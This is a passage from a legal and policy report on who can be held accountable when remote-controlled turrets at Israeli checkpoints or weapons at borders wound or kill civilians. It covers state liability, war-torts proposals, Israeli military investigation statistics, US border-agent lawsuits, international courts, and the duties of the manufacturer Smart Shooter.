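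The family would also need money, time and experts, and the government might declare the software a state secret. Human Rights Watch considers a no-fault fund like those for people injured by vaccines, where claimants need only prove harm. It doubts that many governments would agree to one, and objects that payment without a finding of fault neither deters nor condemns. That objection is sound, but a family that has lost its main earner might still prefer a guaranteed payment soon to waiting years for a judgment it could lose.

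### The state

A state is responsible for what its organs do, whether or not any individual is guilty. This rule is in Article 4 of the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which the UN's International Law Commission drafted. An army is an organ of the state, so the use of a turret that soldiers operate as part of their duties is clearly attributable to the state. Malik and colleagues point out that this is true whether the soldier or the software performed the final step. A much stricter test applies to armed groups outside the state. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that even equipping such a group and choosing its targets was not enough to make the group's acts attributable to the state.

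A state is liable only if it also broke an international obligation. It might argue that the passer-by's death was an honest mistake made while lawfully defending a soldier. But the law-enforcement rules also require careful planning. Perhaps the engineers never tested crossings, the training omitted them, and the orders allowed only three seconds. Each of these failures might not be a crime on its own, but together they could show that the state failed in its duty to protect life. State responsibility can therefore cover cases that criminal law misses because the fault is spread among many people.

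The proof may be easier in occupied territory. Abraham's *Frameworks for Accountability* analyses the ICJ's 2022 judgment on the damage Uganda caused in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which placed most of the burden of proof on Uganda for the area it had occupied. The Congo had to prove only that the wrongful injuries there had happened. If a court treated a checkpoint in the West Bank the same way, the occupying army would have to produce the video and the log to show that it was not to blame.

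The weakness of this route is that the right belongs to states. Abraham explains that injured people may benefit from the reparations but cannot start a case or receive an award directly. Human Rights Watch accepts that assigning responsibility to a state is relatively easy, but wants individuals held responsible too, because punishing them deters others and acknowledges the wrong done to the victim.

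### "War torts" and objections to them

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposes that states should be strictly liable for serious violations of the law of armed conflict by autonomous weapons, meaning that they would pay compensation even if nobody had acted intentionally or recklessly. Her 2016 article draws on tort law, which lets an injured person claim compensation without a criminal conviction. It compares autonomous weapons with the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which injured many strangers although nobody had meant to harm them. Courts developed modern tort law in response to those injuries.

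That version would not help the passer-by's family, because Crootof distinguishes autonomous weapons from remotely operated drones, and the turret belongs with the drones. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) broadened the idea, arguing that the law of war has a gap whatever the weapon. Someone who deliberately attacks civilians can go to prison, and a state that breaks the law owes reparations, but nobody has to pay for lawful acts that harm civilians by accident. Under her broader proposal, states would pay for acts in armed conflict that harm civilians, whether or not those acts were lawful. The family would not have to prove what the operator noticed, what the commander knew or why the lock jumped. She also expects that having to pay would give states a reason to prevent such harm.

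Abraham objects that the proposal covers too much and blurs the difference between permissible harm and a wrong. If the turret had hit the man with the firebomb and a fragment had then lawfully killed the passer-by, the passer-by's family would receive compensation, just as they would if a reckless operator had shot him. Crootof answers that torts and crimes would overlap but serve different purposes, as they do within countries. A claims body could also meet part of the objection by stating in each decision whether the shot was lawful, since a family might otherwise receive compensation without learning whether anyone had done wrong.

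A rich army could also treat the payments as a routine expense. Payments from the general budget would have little effect on the unit that ran the turret. If the money came from the unit's own funds, its officers might ask why the lock kept jumping. But they might also be tempted to hide injuries, so the claims body would need to accept evidence from hospitals and witnesses.

The proposal is also limited to armed conflict. It would not cover a migrant shot by a border guard in peacetime, and an army could try to avoid paying by describing a checkpoint shooting as police work. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) recommends instead letting civilians harmed in war sue under ordinary tort law. The book argues that states' near-complete immunity from such claims is based on policy concerns rather than legal theory or doctrine, and that those concerns do not justify the immunity.

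States would have to create a war-torts system, and Crootof acknowledged in 2016 that they seemed to have little interest in international tort law. They prefer to set up separate bodies for particular crises, such as the claims commission proposed for Ukraine. In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) considers these bodies helpful only for specific and politically popular groups. States are unlikely to set one up for the family of one man shot at a checkpoint.

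## Investigation, prosecution and compensation after a shooting

No claims body handles these deaths, so the family of someone killed by a checkpoint turret has to use existing investigators and courts. Much of the evidence would be in the weapon's computer, which belongs to the force the family is accusing.

### What the weapon could record

In the invented case of the passer-by with the shopping, the video would show the man with the firebomb running behind him. The lock data would show which of the two the software was following at each moment. The control log would give the times of the trigger pull and the shot. The radio traffic might show that a superior had ordered the shot or had warned operators about the lock.

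These records help only if their clocks are synchronized. The lock jumped to the wrong person one second before the operator pulled the trigger. If the video clock was a second and a half fast, the operator would seem to have fired at the right man before the lock jumped. An investigator also needs the video as the operator saw it, with the software's marks, because the raw camera footage would not show that the lock had moved.

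It is unclear which of these records the turrets in Hebron and al-Aroub store, or for how long. Military police can demand them in a criminal investigation, but a victim's lawyer can only request them. In an Israeli court, the defence minister can sign a certificate withholding evidence that might harm state security, and only a Supreme Court justice can override it. Israeli military law also keeps operational debriefings confidential and bars prosecutors from using them as evidence, so that soldiers will be frank about mistakes. That rule should not cover a recording the weapon made before the debriefing, but it may cover a summary officers wrote from the recording.

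After the first Gaza fence protest in 2018, the Israeli army's spokesperson tweeted "we know where every bullet landed" and soon deleted it, according to *Unwilling and Unable* (2021), a report by the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights (PCHR) and the Israeli group B'Tselem. On the day of that protest, a soldier shot Muhammad al-'Ajuri, a teenage runner, who was about 300 metres from the fence with his back to the soldiers. He lost his leg. When PCHR complained on his behalf, army lawyers asked it to describe where the soldiers had been, how many there were and what weapons they used.

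No published inquiry into a shooting at a border or checkpoint appears to have used the firing log or lock data of a remote-controlled weapon. The one prosecution for a death at the fence protests involved an ordinary weapon, but it suggests what such data could add. On 13 July 2018 a soldier killed 14-year-old Othman Hiles as the boy climbed the fence. The investigation file contained summaries of operation logs, medical records and testimony, including from people who had watched a video afterwards. The soldier admitted firing the fatal shot, and others confirmed it.

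Military prosecutors nonetheless decided that they could not prove to a criminal standard that the shot had caused the death. They did not have the bullet, which Israeli investigators cannot normally recover from Gaza. They charged the soldier with abusing his authority to the point of endangering life or health, and he served 30 days of military community service after a plea bargain. If the gun had logged where it was aimed and when it fired, investigators could have matched the log to a video of the boy falling, and the missing bullet would have mattered much less.

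Better records would not help where the rule for shooting is vague. A sniper who served at the fence protests told Israeli television in 2021 that once he had judged someone a main inciter and received permission to shoot, nobody could watch the footage later and prove him wrong. The label covers anyone who "fans the flames", so video cannot disprove it the way it could disprove a claim that a man ran at a soldier with a knife.

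Recordings help only if investigators are willing to use them. The Israeli army opened 57 criminal investigations into the deaths of detainees in its custody, and none led to an indictment, although the deaths happened in places with security cameras. The army said it could not identify suspects in most cases, according to Anadolu's *İsrail ordusu, Gazze'den alıkoyduğu Filistinli esirlerin ölümüne ilişkin soruşturmaları dava açmadan kapattı* (2026), which summarises a Haaretz report. After a shooting by a remote-controlled turret, the duty roster and control log should at least identify the operator.

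### From complaint to indictment in Israel

A case against an Israeli soldier can pass through five stages, most of which Yesh Din's *Law Enforcement on Israeli Soldiers Suspected of Harming Palestinians and Their Property* (2024) describes for the West Bank:

1. The Military Advocate General's Corps, the army's legal branch, receives a complaint. In 2018–2022 it received 24% of them through units' own operational reports and 12% from human rights groups.
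2. Army lawyers close the complaint, order a criminal investigation immediately or ask for a factual inquiry first.
3. If there is an inquiry, it establishes roughly what happened. For Gaza, a separate body of officers, the General Staff Fact-Finding Assessment Mechanism, usually does this.
4. Military police conduct any criminal investigation and question suspects under caution.
5. The Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, decides whether to indict. A family can appeal against a refusal to the attorney general and then petition the High Court.

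Most complaints go no further than the third stage. Of 732 West Bank complaints in 2019–2022, army lawyers sent 530 to a factual inquiry and closed 338 of those without a criminal investigation. When the army says it is "investigating" a shooting, it may mean only an inquiry. In March 2026, for example, it told the Associated Press that it was investigating and that an "initial review" had found that a reservist had shot two Palestinians in the south Hebron Hills, one of whom died. Associated Press' *A 3rd Palestinian has been killed in the West Bank this week* (2026) does not specify whether military police were involved.

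Since 2011, Israeli army policy has required an immediate criminal investigation whenever soldiers kill a Palestinian in the West Bank, except in "actual combat". Yesh Din, an Israeli group that represents victims, says the army now interprets that exception very broadly. In February 2022 soldiers killed 13-year-old Muhammad Salah near the town of al-Khadr. The army closed the case after a factual inquiry, on the grounds that he had thrown a firebomb at the soldiers. Yesh Din appealed, arguing that he was no longer an immediate danger once he had thrown it. In a similar shooting by a remote-controlled weapon, a time-stamped recording could show whether the operator fired before or after the throw, which could decide the case.

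Many people never complain. A man whom Yesh Din calls M. said that soldiers at a checkpoint near the village of Deir Nidham beat him in October 2022 and cracked his shin. He told the group that he would have complained, and risked years without permission to enter Israel, if he had known that the soldier would be punished, but he did not expect that to happen.

Delay can also destroy evidence. Military police first questioned the soldier who shot Othman Hiles more than three months after the death. Surveillance systems often overwrite old footage, so an army that waits that long has to order the unit to preserve its recordings right after the shooting. In 2013 PCHR complained about 32 Palestinians killed and 36 injured in fighting in Gaza the year before, and in December 2020 it learned that the authorities had lost the paper files.

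### How often complaints lead to charges

The Military Advocate General's office released the latest West Bank figures to Yesh Din under the freedom of information law. The Times of Israel's *Less than 1% of complaints against soldiers in West Bank* (2026) reported them in January. The totals for Gaza before October 2023 come from The Independent and from +972 Magazine's *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended* (2026), an article by a Yesh Din employee. PCHR reports the army's count for the fence protests.

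| Cases | Complaints or referrals | Criminal investigations | Indictments |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Bank, all alleged harm, 2016–2024 | 2,427 | 552 | 23 |
| West Bank, killings only, 2016–2024 | 696 | 195 | 2 |
| Gaza, incidents sent to the fact-finding mechanism before October 2023 | 664 | 41 | 1 |
| Gaza, deaths during the period of the fence protests, as of April 2021 | 234 | 36 | 1 for a death at a protest |

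The first row's total includes the killings, and the two Gaza rows overlap. The 234 deaths include some unrelated to the protests, and three of the 36 investigations did not go through the fact-finding mechanism.

The army opened a criminal investigation into only 28% of the reported killings in the West Bank, so in most cases nobody questioned the soldiers as suspects. A low indictment rate does not prove that soldiers acted unlawfully, because some complaints are surely unfounded and some of the killings were lawful.

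The share of reported killings that the army investigates seems to have fallen. In 2018–2022 the army opened 107 investigations for 219 reported killings, or 49%. If the 2016–2024 totals use the same method, subtracting these figures from them leaves 88 investigations for 477 killings, or 18%, for 2016, 2017, 2023 and 2024 together. The army may have treated more of the later deaths as combat deaths, and it may have opened some investigations after the count. Even so, the drop is large given that army policy makes such investigations the norm.

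One of the two indictments for killings concerned Elor Azaria, a soldier who shot a wounded and disarmed Palestinian attacker in Hebron in 2016. The decisive footage came from a Palestinian volunteer for B'Tselem, not from an army camera. The other indictment concerned a soldier who, in March 2019, fired from a watchtower near Bethlehem on a family whose car had been in an accident. He seriously wounded the father and killed Ahmad Manasra, who had come to help. A military court convicted the soldier of negligent homicide and, under a plea bargain, sentenced him to three months of military community service. He used an ordinary weapon, but a turret's operator could make the same mistake, since people rushing to a crashed car can look like attackers from a distance.

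Nobody has faced charges for killing a Palestinian civilian in the West Bank since 2020, according to a Guardian analysis summarised in Daily Sabah's *Israelis have near-total impunity in W. Bank Palestinian killings*. Soldiers and settlers killed at least 1,100 there in that period.

Injuries receive even less attention, which matters most for turrets that fire less-lethal rounds. PCHR and B'Tselem knew of no investigation into the injuries of any of the more than 13,000 people wounded at the fence protests. In the West Bank, 74% of complaints about shootings in 2018–2022 involved a death, although gunfire usually wounds many more people than it kills. A system that responds mainly to deaths would overlook most people blinded or disabled by sponge-tipped bullets.

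The figures for Gaza since October 2023 are still changing. The Israeli army filed three indictments in the first 18 months of the war, according to Drop Site News' *There Have Only Been 3 Criminal Indictments Against Israeli Soldiers*. In August 2026 it opened criminal investigations into the killings of a young girl, Hind Rajab, and of 15 emergency and aid workers, but declined to open one into the deaths of seven World Central Kitchen workers, according to Khaleej Times' *Israel opens criminal probes over killings of Hind Rajab, Gaza rescue workers* (2026). By then the fact-finding mechanism had finished reviewing about 150 incidents from the war, according to The Yeshiva World's *IDF PROBES* (2026).

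On 3 November 2026 the Military Advocate General, Major General Itay Offir, announced "a fair number of indictments" over soldiers' conduct in Gaza and 12 convictions for crimes in the West Bank. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF indicted a 'fair number' of soldiers over Gaza conduct* could not establish what the soldiers had done, so the indictments could be for theft as well as killing. Two months earlier, +972 Magazine had counted only two convictions for harming Palestinians since October 2023. The conviction totals may differ because they cover different offences and victims, or because courts convicted more soldiers in the meantime.

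### Whether the army can investigate itself

The army says it examines every report of misconduct, whatever its source, and denies delaying investigations. It also argues that the fact-finding teams are independent enough because their members are outside the chain of command for the events they examine, and that the attorney general and the Supreme Court supervise its lawyers. Some of the obstacles it cites are real. Its investigators usually cannot visit the scene in Gaza, and many witnesses do not want to testify to the army that shot them, but neither obstacle would prevent it from examining the video and log of its own gun.

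PCHR and B'Tselem reply that the Military Advocate General has a conflict of interest. His office advises commanders on the open-fire rules and then decides whether to investigate shootings that followed those rules. The attorney general, who hears appeals, had personally approved the rules for the fence protests. The High Court upheld those rules in 2018 without reading them. PCHR disputes the state's explanation for this, saying the petitioners had refused only a secret intelligence briefing and did not object to the judges reading the rules.

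In the Hiles investigation, senior officers testified that they had briefed the troops clearly, including on limits on shooting children, but several soldiers did not know of those limits and some could not remember the briefing. The soldier who fired believed he had to stop anyone from climbing the fence. Military police also questioned his company commander and team commander under caution, but prosecutors charged only the soldier who fired. PCHR and B'Tselem found that nobody had investigated the senior officers and officials who set the open-fire policy.

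Commanders may also influence the pace of an inquiry. The Jerusalem Post reported that some army sources accused the head of Southern Command, Major General Yaniv Asor, of blocking or slowing most investigations in Gaza. Asor's command covers the Yellow Line, so a family seeking the log of a crane-mounted gun there might depend on his subordinates.

One remedy would be to copy each weapon's records automatically to a civilian body outside the defence ministry. That body could confirm that a recording existed, prevent a unit from deleting it and hand it to a judge, without needing to publish it.

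### Compensation claims in Israel

A Palestinian can sue the state in an Israeli civil court, but the *Civil Wrongs (Liability of the State) Law* of 1952 exempts the state from paying for damage that its forces cause in a "war operation". The Knesset widened that exemption in 2002 and again in 2012. An operation against terrorism, hostile acts or insurrection can now qualify because of its aim, its location or the threat to the forces, even if nobody was endangering the soldiers when they fired. The court can decide first whether the exemption applies and, if it does, dismiss the claim without examining whether the operator was careless.

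A man injured by a turret at a Hebron checkpoint would therefore have to argue that the soldiers were policing. If the turret fired tear gas, he would have a good argument, because armies may use it on people only in law enforcement. If it fired sponge-tipped bullets, the outcome would depend more on what was happening in the street.

The procedure is also hard on claimants. They must notify the defence ministry within 60 days of the injury and sue within two years, much less time than Israeli law usually allows. The criminal process rarely produces evidence that fast. Yesh Din (2020) found that in March 2020, two years after the fence protests began, about 80% of the deaths sent to the fact-finding mechanism were still under review or investigation. In ordinary negligence cases, courts can sometimes shift the burden of proof to a defendant who controlled the dangerous object. The 2002 amendment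 generally prevents them from shifting it to the state, so the claimant has to prove what went wrong inside a weapon that only the army can examine.

People in Gaza have almost no way to claim compensation. The 2012 amendment bars claims by residents of any territory that the government has declared enemy territory, unless they are Israeli citizens, and the government declared Gaza enemy territory in 2014. The Supreme Court upheld this bar in 2022 in the case of Attiya Nabaheen, whom soldiers had shot and paralysed near his family's home in Gaza when he was 15. The bar applies whether or not the shooting was a war operation, so it would also block a claim over a gun at the Yellow Line that fired by mistake. These rules appear to have remained in force in 2026.

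### Claims against American border agents

In the United States, the officials who investigate a shooting are more clearly separate from the agents who fired than they are in Israel, but people across the US border can recover just as little compensation. US border towers are unarmed, so the cases involve agents with ordinary weapons.

When a CBP agent kills or seriously injures someone, CBP's Office of Professional Responsibility investigates. A national review board then decides whether the agent followed the use-of-force policy. The board can recommend changes to training and tactics and refer possible misconduct to others, but it cannot convict an agent or compensate a family. The FBI or local police may run a separate criminal investigation.

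Border camera footage has been used as evidence in an American criminal case. In October 2012 Lonnie Swartz, a Border Patrol agent, fired through the fence at Nogales, Arizona, and killed José Antonio Elena Rodríguez, a 16-year-old on the Mexican side. Federal prosecutors charged Swartz with murder and showed surveillance footage to the jury. Swartz said he was defending himself and other officers from people throwing rocks. In two trials in 2018, juries acquitted him of murder and involuntary manslaughter and could not agree on voluntary manslaughter. The footage helped bring the case to court, but the jurors still had to decide whether his fear was reasonable.

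Civil claims against individual agents have become almost impossible. *Hernández v. Mesa* (2020) concerned Sergio Hernández, a 15-year-old in Mexico whom an agent shot and killed from Texas. His parents sued under *Bivens*, a 1971 ruling that lets people sue federal officers for some constitutional violations. The Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to extend *Bivens* to cross-border shootings, because such cases affect foreign relations and national security, which it left to Congress and the president. The dissenting justices said that where the bullet landed should not matter, since the agent had fired from American soil.

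*Egbert v. Boule* (2022) barred the same kind of lawsuit by people inside the country. Robert Boule, an innkeeper near the Canadian border in Washington State, said that a Border Patrol agent had thrown him to the ground on his own property. The court held that he could not sue the agent for excessive force. One of its reasons was that the Border Patrol already had a complaints procedure, even though complainants have no right to take part in it or appeal to a court. In Boule's case, the agency had investigated for a year and taken no action against the agent.

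The remaining civil route is the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government. Claimants must first file with the agency within two years, and a judge decides the case without a jury. The act allows claims for assault by law-enforcement officers, so someone an agent wrongly shot in Arizona could win compensation. But it excludes any claim "arising in a foreign country". The Supreme Court held in 2004 that this exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad, even if the wrongful decision was made in the United States. If CBP ever armed a tower, people hit by a faulty shot could therefore sue under the act only if they were on the US side of the border.

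Another exclusion protects choices based on policy. The government could argue that buying a particular weapon, or accepting a certain error rate, was such a choice. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that the permission to sue over assaults by officers does not remove this protection. The family of someone shot by a remote-controlled gun would therefore do better to focus on the operator's mistake than on the purchase.

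Internal oversight has meanwhile shrunk. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security moved to close two immigration ombudsman's offices and its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which had about 150 employees and investigated complaints against CBP and other agencies. The department said the three offices obstructed immigration enforcement. After rights groups sued, it committed to keep performing the offices' statutory duties, with far fewer people. It is unclear how much of that capacity had returned by late 2026. The civil rights office could never discipline an agent or pay a victim, but it could look for patterns across complaints. The cuts also weaken the reasoning in *Egbert*, which left Boule to rely on the executive branch to police itself.

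### What international and foreign courts can order

When national routes fail, victims can look abroad, although only some of these courts accept complaints from individuals.

| Court | Against whom | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| International Criminal Court (ICC) | Individuals | Arrest, prison, fines, and reparations that the convicted person owes to victims |
| International Court of Justice (ICJ), in a dispute between states | A state that has accepted its jurisdiction | Binding orders to stop a violation, preserve evidence or compensate another state |
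| ICJ, in an advisory opinion | Nobody directly | A statement of the law, which is not binding in itself |
| Criminal courts in other countries | Individuals, usually only if they are present | Prison and, in some countries, compensation |

None of these courts can convict a company of a war crime under the ICC's rules or order an army to redesign a turret. However, an ICJ judgment could require a state to change how it uses its turrets.

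The ICC can try war crimes committed on the territory of its members, which include Palestine, even if the suspect's own country has not joined. Its prosecutor opened an investigation in March 2021, after stating that it would also cover lethal and non-lethal means used against the fence protesters. Injuries from less-lethal weapons could therefore be covered, but the court takes only cases of sufficient gravity, and one sponge-tipped bullet fired at a checkpoint would probably not qualify. An order to shoot anyone who crosses the Yellow Line would be a much more likely subject, because it could connect many deaths to the officers who issued it.

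The International Criminal Court (ICC) must leave a case to a state that is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. Judges first ask whether the state is pursuing the same person for substantially the same conduct. The ICC can proceed if the state is not doing so, or if it is unwilling or unable to act genuinely. Signs of unwillingness include proceedings meant to shield the suspect, unjustified delay and a lack of independence. Inability usually means that the justice system has collapsed or cannot obtain the suspect or the evidence.

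Israel argues that its own system meets this test. Critics point out that it almost never investigates the people who write the orders. According to the International Commission of Jurists (2022), a lawyers' organisation, the army received 500 complaints about 360 incidents after the 2014 Gaza war and opened 31 criminal investigations. Only three soldiers were convicted, all for looting. Those convictions would not block an ICC case against a general over unlawful attacks, because that case would concern a different person and different conduct.

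Noam Tibon, a reserve general who once headed the fact-finding mechanism, said in 2018 that its work gave "tremendous protection to IDF soldiers and IDF commanders" against prosecution in The Hague. PCHR treats this as evidence that the investigations are a façade. It could equally mean that honest investigations are the best protection, because the ICC is supposed to leave cases to states that genuinely investigate them. The outcomes of the investigations are stronger evidence of whether they are genuine than Tibon's motive is.

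The doubts grew in March 2026, when Offir withdrew the charges that his predecessor, Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, had filed against five soldiers accused of abusing a detainee at the Sde Teiman military prison (Shany and Cohen, 2026, *End of the Sde Teiman Abuse Case*). Tomer-Yerushalmi had resigned after admitting that she approved the leak of surveillance footage from the prison. Amnesty International (2026) called the withdrawal proof that Israel was unwilling or unable to prosecute. One abandoned case cannot establish that for every other case, but it shows that a prosecution can collapse even when there is surveillance footage.

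The Jerusalem Post reports that Israel's army has withheld details of most of the cases it has closed because it fears that international courts will misuse them. This secrecy weakens Israel's argument that the ICC should defer to its investigations, because a state seeking deference has to give the judges evidence of what its investigators did. In December 2025 the ICC's appeals judges rejected Israel's argument that the prosecutor should have notified it again and given it a new chance to claim the cases before investigating events after 7 October 2023. The court has issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant over the war in Gaza, but it has no police and relies on member states to make arrests.

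The ICC is less useful at other borders. A shooting by a border guard in peacetime is not a war crime, and it can be a crime against humanity only as part of a wider attack on civilians. This limit applies even when the shot lands in a member state, such as Mexico, Greece or South Korea.

The ICJ deals only with states. In its advisory opinion of 19 July 2024, it found that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful and had to end as rapidly as possible. It also found that Israel's excessive use of force against Palestinians was inconsistent with its obligations, and that Israel owed reparation to the people its unlawful acts had harmed. Other states must not help maintain the situation. The opinion did not examine turrets, or Israel's conduct in Gaza after 7 October 2023.

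In September 2024 the UN General Assembly called for an international register of damage, which could record Palestinians' claims until there was an agreement to pay them. Someone shot by a turret would therefore have good reason to keep medical records and a dated statement, even if no Israeli court would hear the case.

The ICJ can also protect evidence in disputes between states. In January 2024, in South Africa's genocide case, it ordered Israel to preserve evidence related to the alleged acts in Gaza. The order is binding and could cover the logs of remote-controlled guns there if they bear on those allegations. It does not entitle victims to see the logs or extend to Hebron.

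Courts in third states can act without waiting for either body. The Fourth Geneva Convention requires every state party to search for people suspected of grave breaches, which include wilfully killing protected civilians, and to try them or hand them over to another state for trial. Prosecutions in third states can succeed, as in 2022, when a German court sentenced a former Syrian intelligence officer, Anwar Raslan, to life in prison for crimes against humanity committed in Damascus. Investigations of Israeli soldiers in third states have so far mostly been short-lived. In January 2025 a Brazilian judge ordered police to investigate a soldier on holiday, who left the country. In July 2025 Belgian police questioned two Israelis at a music festival and released them, and prosecutors then referred the matter to the ICC.

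The campaigners behind the Brazilian and Belgian complaints relied heavily on soldiers' online posts. An operator who fires from a control room is unlikely to appear in a video posted by a soldier, and the victim never sees the operator's face. Unless the army releases the log, a foreign prosecutor may be unable to name a suspect even after establishing which tower fired.

Immunity can also block civil claims abroad. Ismail Ziada, a Dutch-Palestinian man who lost his mother and other relatives in an Israeli airstrike on Gaza in 2014, sued two former Israeli commanders in the Netherlands. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the commanders were immune because they had acted on behalf of the state. This immunity covers officials, so it would not automatically protect a private company that supplied the weapon.

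## Manufacturers, export licences and investors

The companies that sell turrets and checkpoint cameras have human rights responsibilities of their own, but few of these are legally enforceable. The main standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, a company should avoid causing or contributing to abuses. It should also try to prevent abuses that customers commit with its products, even if its only involvement was the sale.

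The principles call the necessary checks "human rights due diligence". For a company selling a turret to stand over a checkpoint, this would involve:

- finding out before the sale who uses the checkpoint and how the weapon could hurt them, including by asking residents;
- using the contract to reduce the danger, for example by requiring the army to report injuries;
- checking after delivery how soldiers use the turret, and pressing the army to change harmful practices;
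- considering whether to stop supplying an army that refuses, and helping to compensate injured people if the company contributed to the harm.

Citing United Nations guidance for conflict zones, Amnesty International wrote that companies must repeat these checks regularly and whenever circumstances change. If an army bought a turret to fire sponge-tipped bullets and later decided to fire tear gas from it, the maker should therefore check again who might be hurt.

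Under the principles, an arms company's responsibility does not depend on what its government allows, so the company could not rely on the argument that its government approved the sale and is better placed to judge the risks. But the principles are guidance, and no court can enforce them directly. The European Union's 2024 due-diligence directive turns some of the guidance into law, but after amendments adopted in early 2026 it covers only companies with more than €1.5 billion in annual turnover. It also excludes the distribution of weapons once a state has licensed their export. Smart Shooter, which makes the West Bank turrets, would be far too small to be covered. It estimated its 2025 revenue at about $36.5 million, according to *Bringing air force precision fire to light weapons*, a Globes interview with its chief executive, Michal Mor.

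### Complaints to national contact points

People who think a company has ignored these standards can complain to a national contact point, a government office that promotes the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. The Guidelines are recommendations that include similar human rights duties. According to ERI's *OECD Annual Report on National Contact Point Activity in 2025* (2026), 52 countries participate. The office can offer mediation and, if that fails, publish its conclusions and recommendations. It cannot fine a company, cancel a contract or award compensation.

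The most relevant case concerned G4S, a British security company that serviced baggage scanners and metal detectors at Israeli military checkpoints. Lawyers for Palestinian Human Rights, a British group, complained to the British contact point, which published its conclusions in *Lawyers for Palestinian Human Rights (LPHR) & G4S PLC* (2015).

Both sides welcomed parts of the contact point's findings. The law firm Leigh Day, in *Government trade body finds G4S violating human rights obligations towards Palestinians*, reported "significant failures" to respect human rights and to prevent or reduce harm linked to the company's business. G4S quoted a passage in which the contact point found no "general failure" and no failure in the company's own operations. According to Lawyers for Palestinian Human Rights' *G4S and Israel’s military checkpoints* (2015), G4S had failed by not trying to address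 harm associated with its activities. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can fail in this way without its own staff mistreating anyone.

The complainants wanted G4S to end the contracts immediately, though they acknowledged in *LPHR Commentary on the UK National Contact Point Final Statement* that this went beyond the contact point's recommendations. In December 2016 G4S agreed to sell its Israeli business to an Israeli investment firm. The complaint may have added to the pressure on G4S, but selling the business would not by itself remove scanners from checkpoints.

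Israel has its own contact point, which officials from Latvia and the Netherlands helped to review for the OECD's *National Contact Point for Responsible Business Conduct Peer Reviews* (2025). A Hebron resident could try to complain there about Smart Shooter, which has subsidiaries in the United States, Germany and Australia. The contact point is an Israeli government office, so it would be asked to criticise a company that supplies another part of the same government.

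### Smart Shooter's customers

Smart Shooter sells mostly rifle sights. Globes reported that small-arms systems brought in about 90% of the company's revenue, so remote-controlled weapon stations accounted for about 10% at most. Mor told the newspaper that the company had customers in 25 countries.

The 2026 contracts follow the same pattern. The table combines a company announcement in EDR Magazine, *Smart Shooter to supply additional SMASH Hopper systems* (2026), with The Jerusalem Post's *Smart Shooter secures $150m. contract for SMASH 2000LE counter-drone systems*.

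| Month in 2026 | Buyer | Product | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | US counter-drone task force | Fire-control systems | $2.4 million, or $4.7 million with options |
| May | US Army | Rifle sights | $10.7 million |
| May | Israeli Defense Ministry | Hopper weapon stations | 6.7 million shekels, or 14.6 million with options |
| June | US Navy | Fire-control systems | $1.8 million |
| June | US Marine Corps | Portable fire-control systems | $3.4 million, or $5.8 million with options |
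| June | Israeli Defense Ministry | Hopper weapon stations | 5.8 million shekels, or 7.4 million with options |
| September | US counter-drone task force | Rifle sights for use against drones | Up to $150 million over three years |

The September figure is a maximum, and the task force will decide how much to order. In November a European NATO member placed a further order worth about $1.1 million, according to CPM Defence Network's *Smart Shooter erhält Auftrag im Wert von 1,1 Mio. US-Dollar* (2026).

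Only the two Israeli orders are known to be for weapon stations. Together they are worth 12.5 million shekels, or 22 million including all options. The company's announcement of the June order does not specify where the army will put the new stations.

Smart Shooter could probably give up checkpoint turrets without losing much revenue directly, but offending the Defense Ministry would cost it more. Israel provided 36% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2025, mainly through the ministry's research directorate, according to Globes' *Smart Shooter plans NIS 200m TASE offering*. The Guiding Principles would require the company to press the army to change how it uses a turret, but this dependence makes that hard.

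### The company's position on human control

Mor has consistently said that a person decides whether to fire. In 2022 she said a person must choose the turret's target, and in March 2026 she told Globes that the rifle sight "is not an autonomous system". She expects armies to rely more on algorithms when soldiers cannot take in everything around them, but believes human judgement will remain essential, even for soldiers watching a screen in a control room.

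She also said that, before that decision, the sight's software starts directing the shooter towards the target as soon as the shooter turns it on, then "locks in and suggests releasing the shot". A soldier who follows those prompts is still in control in Mor's sense, because the weapon doesn't fire until the soldier pulls the trigger. But automation bias could make the soldier less likely to question the target. It is unclear whether the turrets prompt their operators in the same way.

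A chief executive's statement does not bind the customer. Smart Shooter has not published a contract that forbids an army to reduce the operator's role, or said what it would do if an army did so.

### "Combat-proven" and the charge of testing on residents

Smart Shooter calls the Hopper "combat-proven" in its May 2026 brochure and uses the same phrase on its product page for stations on tripods, vehicles and fixed masts. In a Haaretz report republished by AURDIP, Hebron activist Issa Amro said Palestinians had become "an object of experimenting and training" for an industry that answers to nobody.

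The marketing claim that the company's technology is "combat-proven" appeared in Army Recognition's *DEFEA 2021* (2021), a report from an arms fair, a year before the Hebron turret pilot began. The claim probably referred to the company's rifle sights. Who Profits, an Israeli research group that campaigns against business involvement in the occupation, reports that the army ordered 2,250 of the sights in 2018 and that soldiers began using them during the Gaza fence protests. Who Profits does not link any particular shooting to a sight.

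The main evidence for the weapon stations is Mor's statement to Globes that the remote version "was fully battle tested in the last war". This is plausible because the army has used Hoppers for several years, but the company has published no figures on how many shots hit the intended target, missed or struck a bystander. Even a good battle record would be weak evidence of how the stations would perform when firing sponge-tipped bullets into a street.

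A US military office tested a version of Smart Shooter's rifle sight in live-fire and field trials, some of them at night, and the company passed in 2023, according to Techtime's *Smart Shooter Unveils Smart Sight for Heavy Machine Guns*. The trials mainly covered shooting down drones, but they show that a buyer can demand evidence before soldiers use the equipment. The Israeli army may have run similar tests in private.

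Good evidence supports the simplest form of the residents' charge. The army told the Associated Press that it was still testing the system, and residents said the turrets at al-Aroub were already firing tear gas over the camp by then. Nobody is known to have asked residents for their consent. Who Profits also lists a turret over Aida refugee camp in Bethlehem but gives no date for it.

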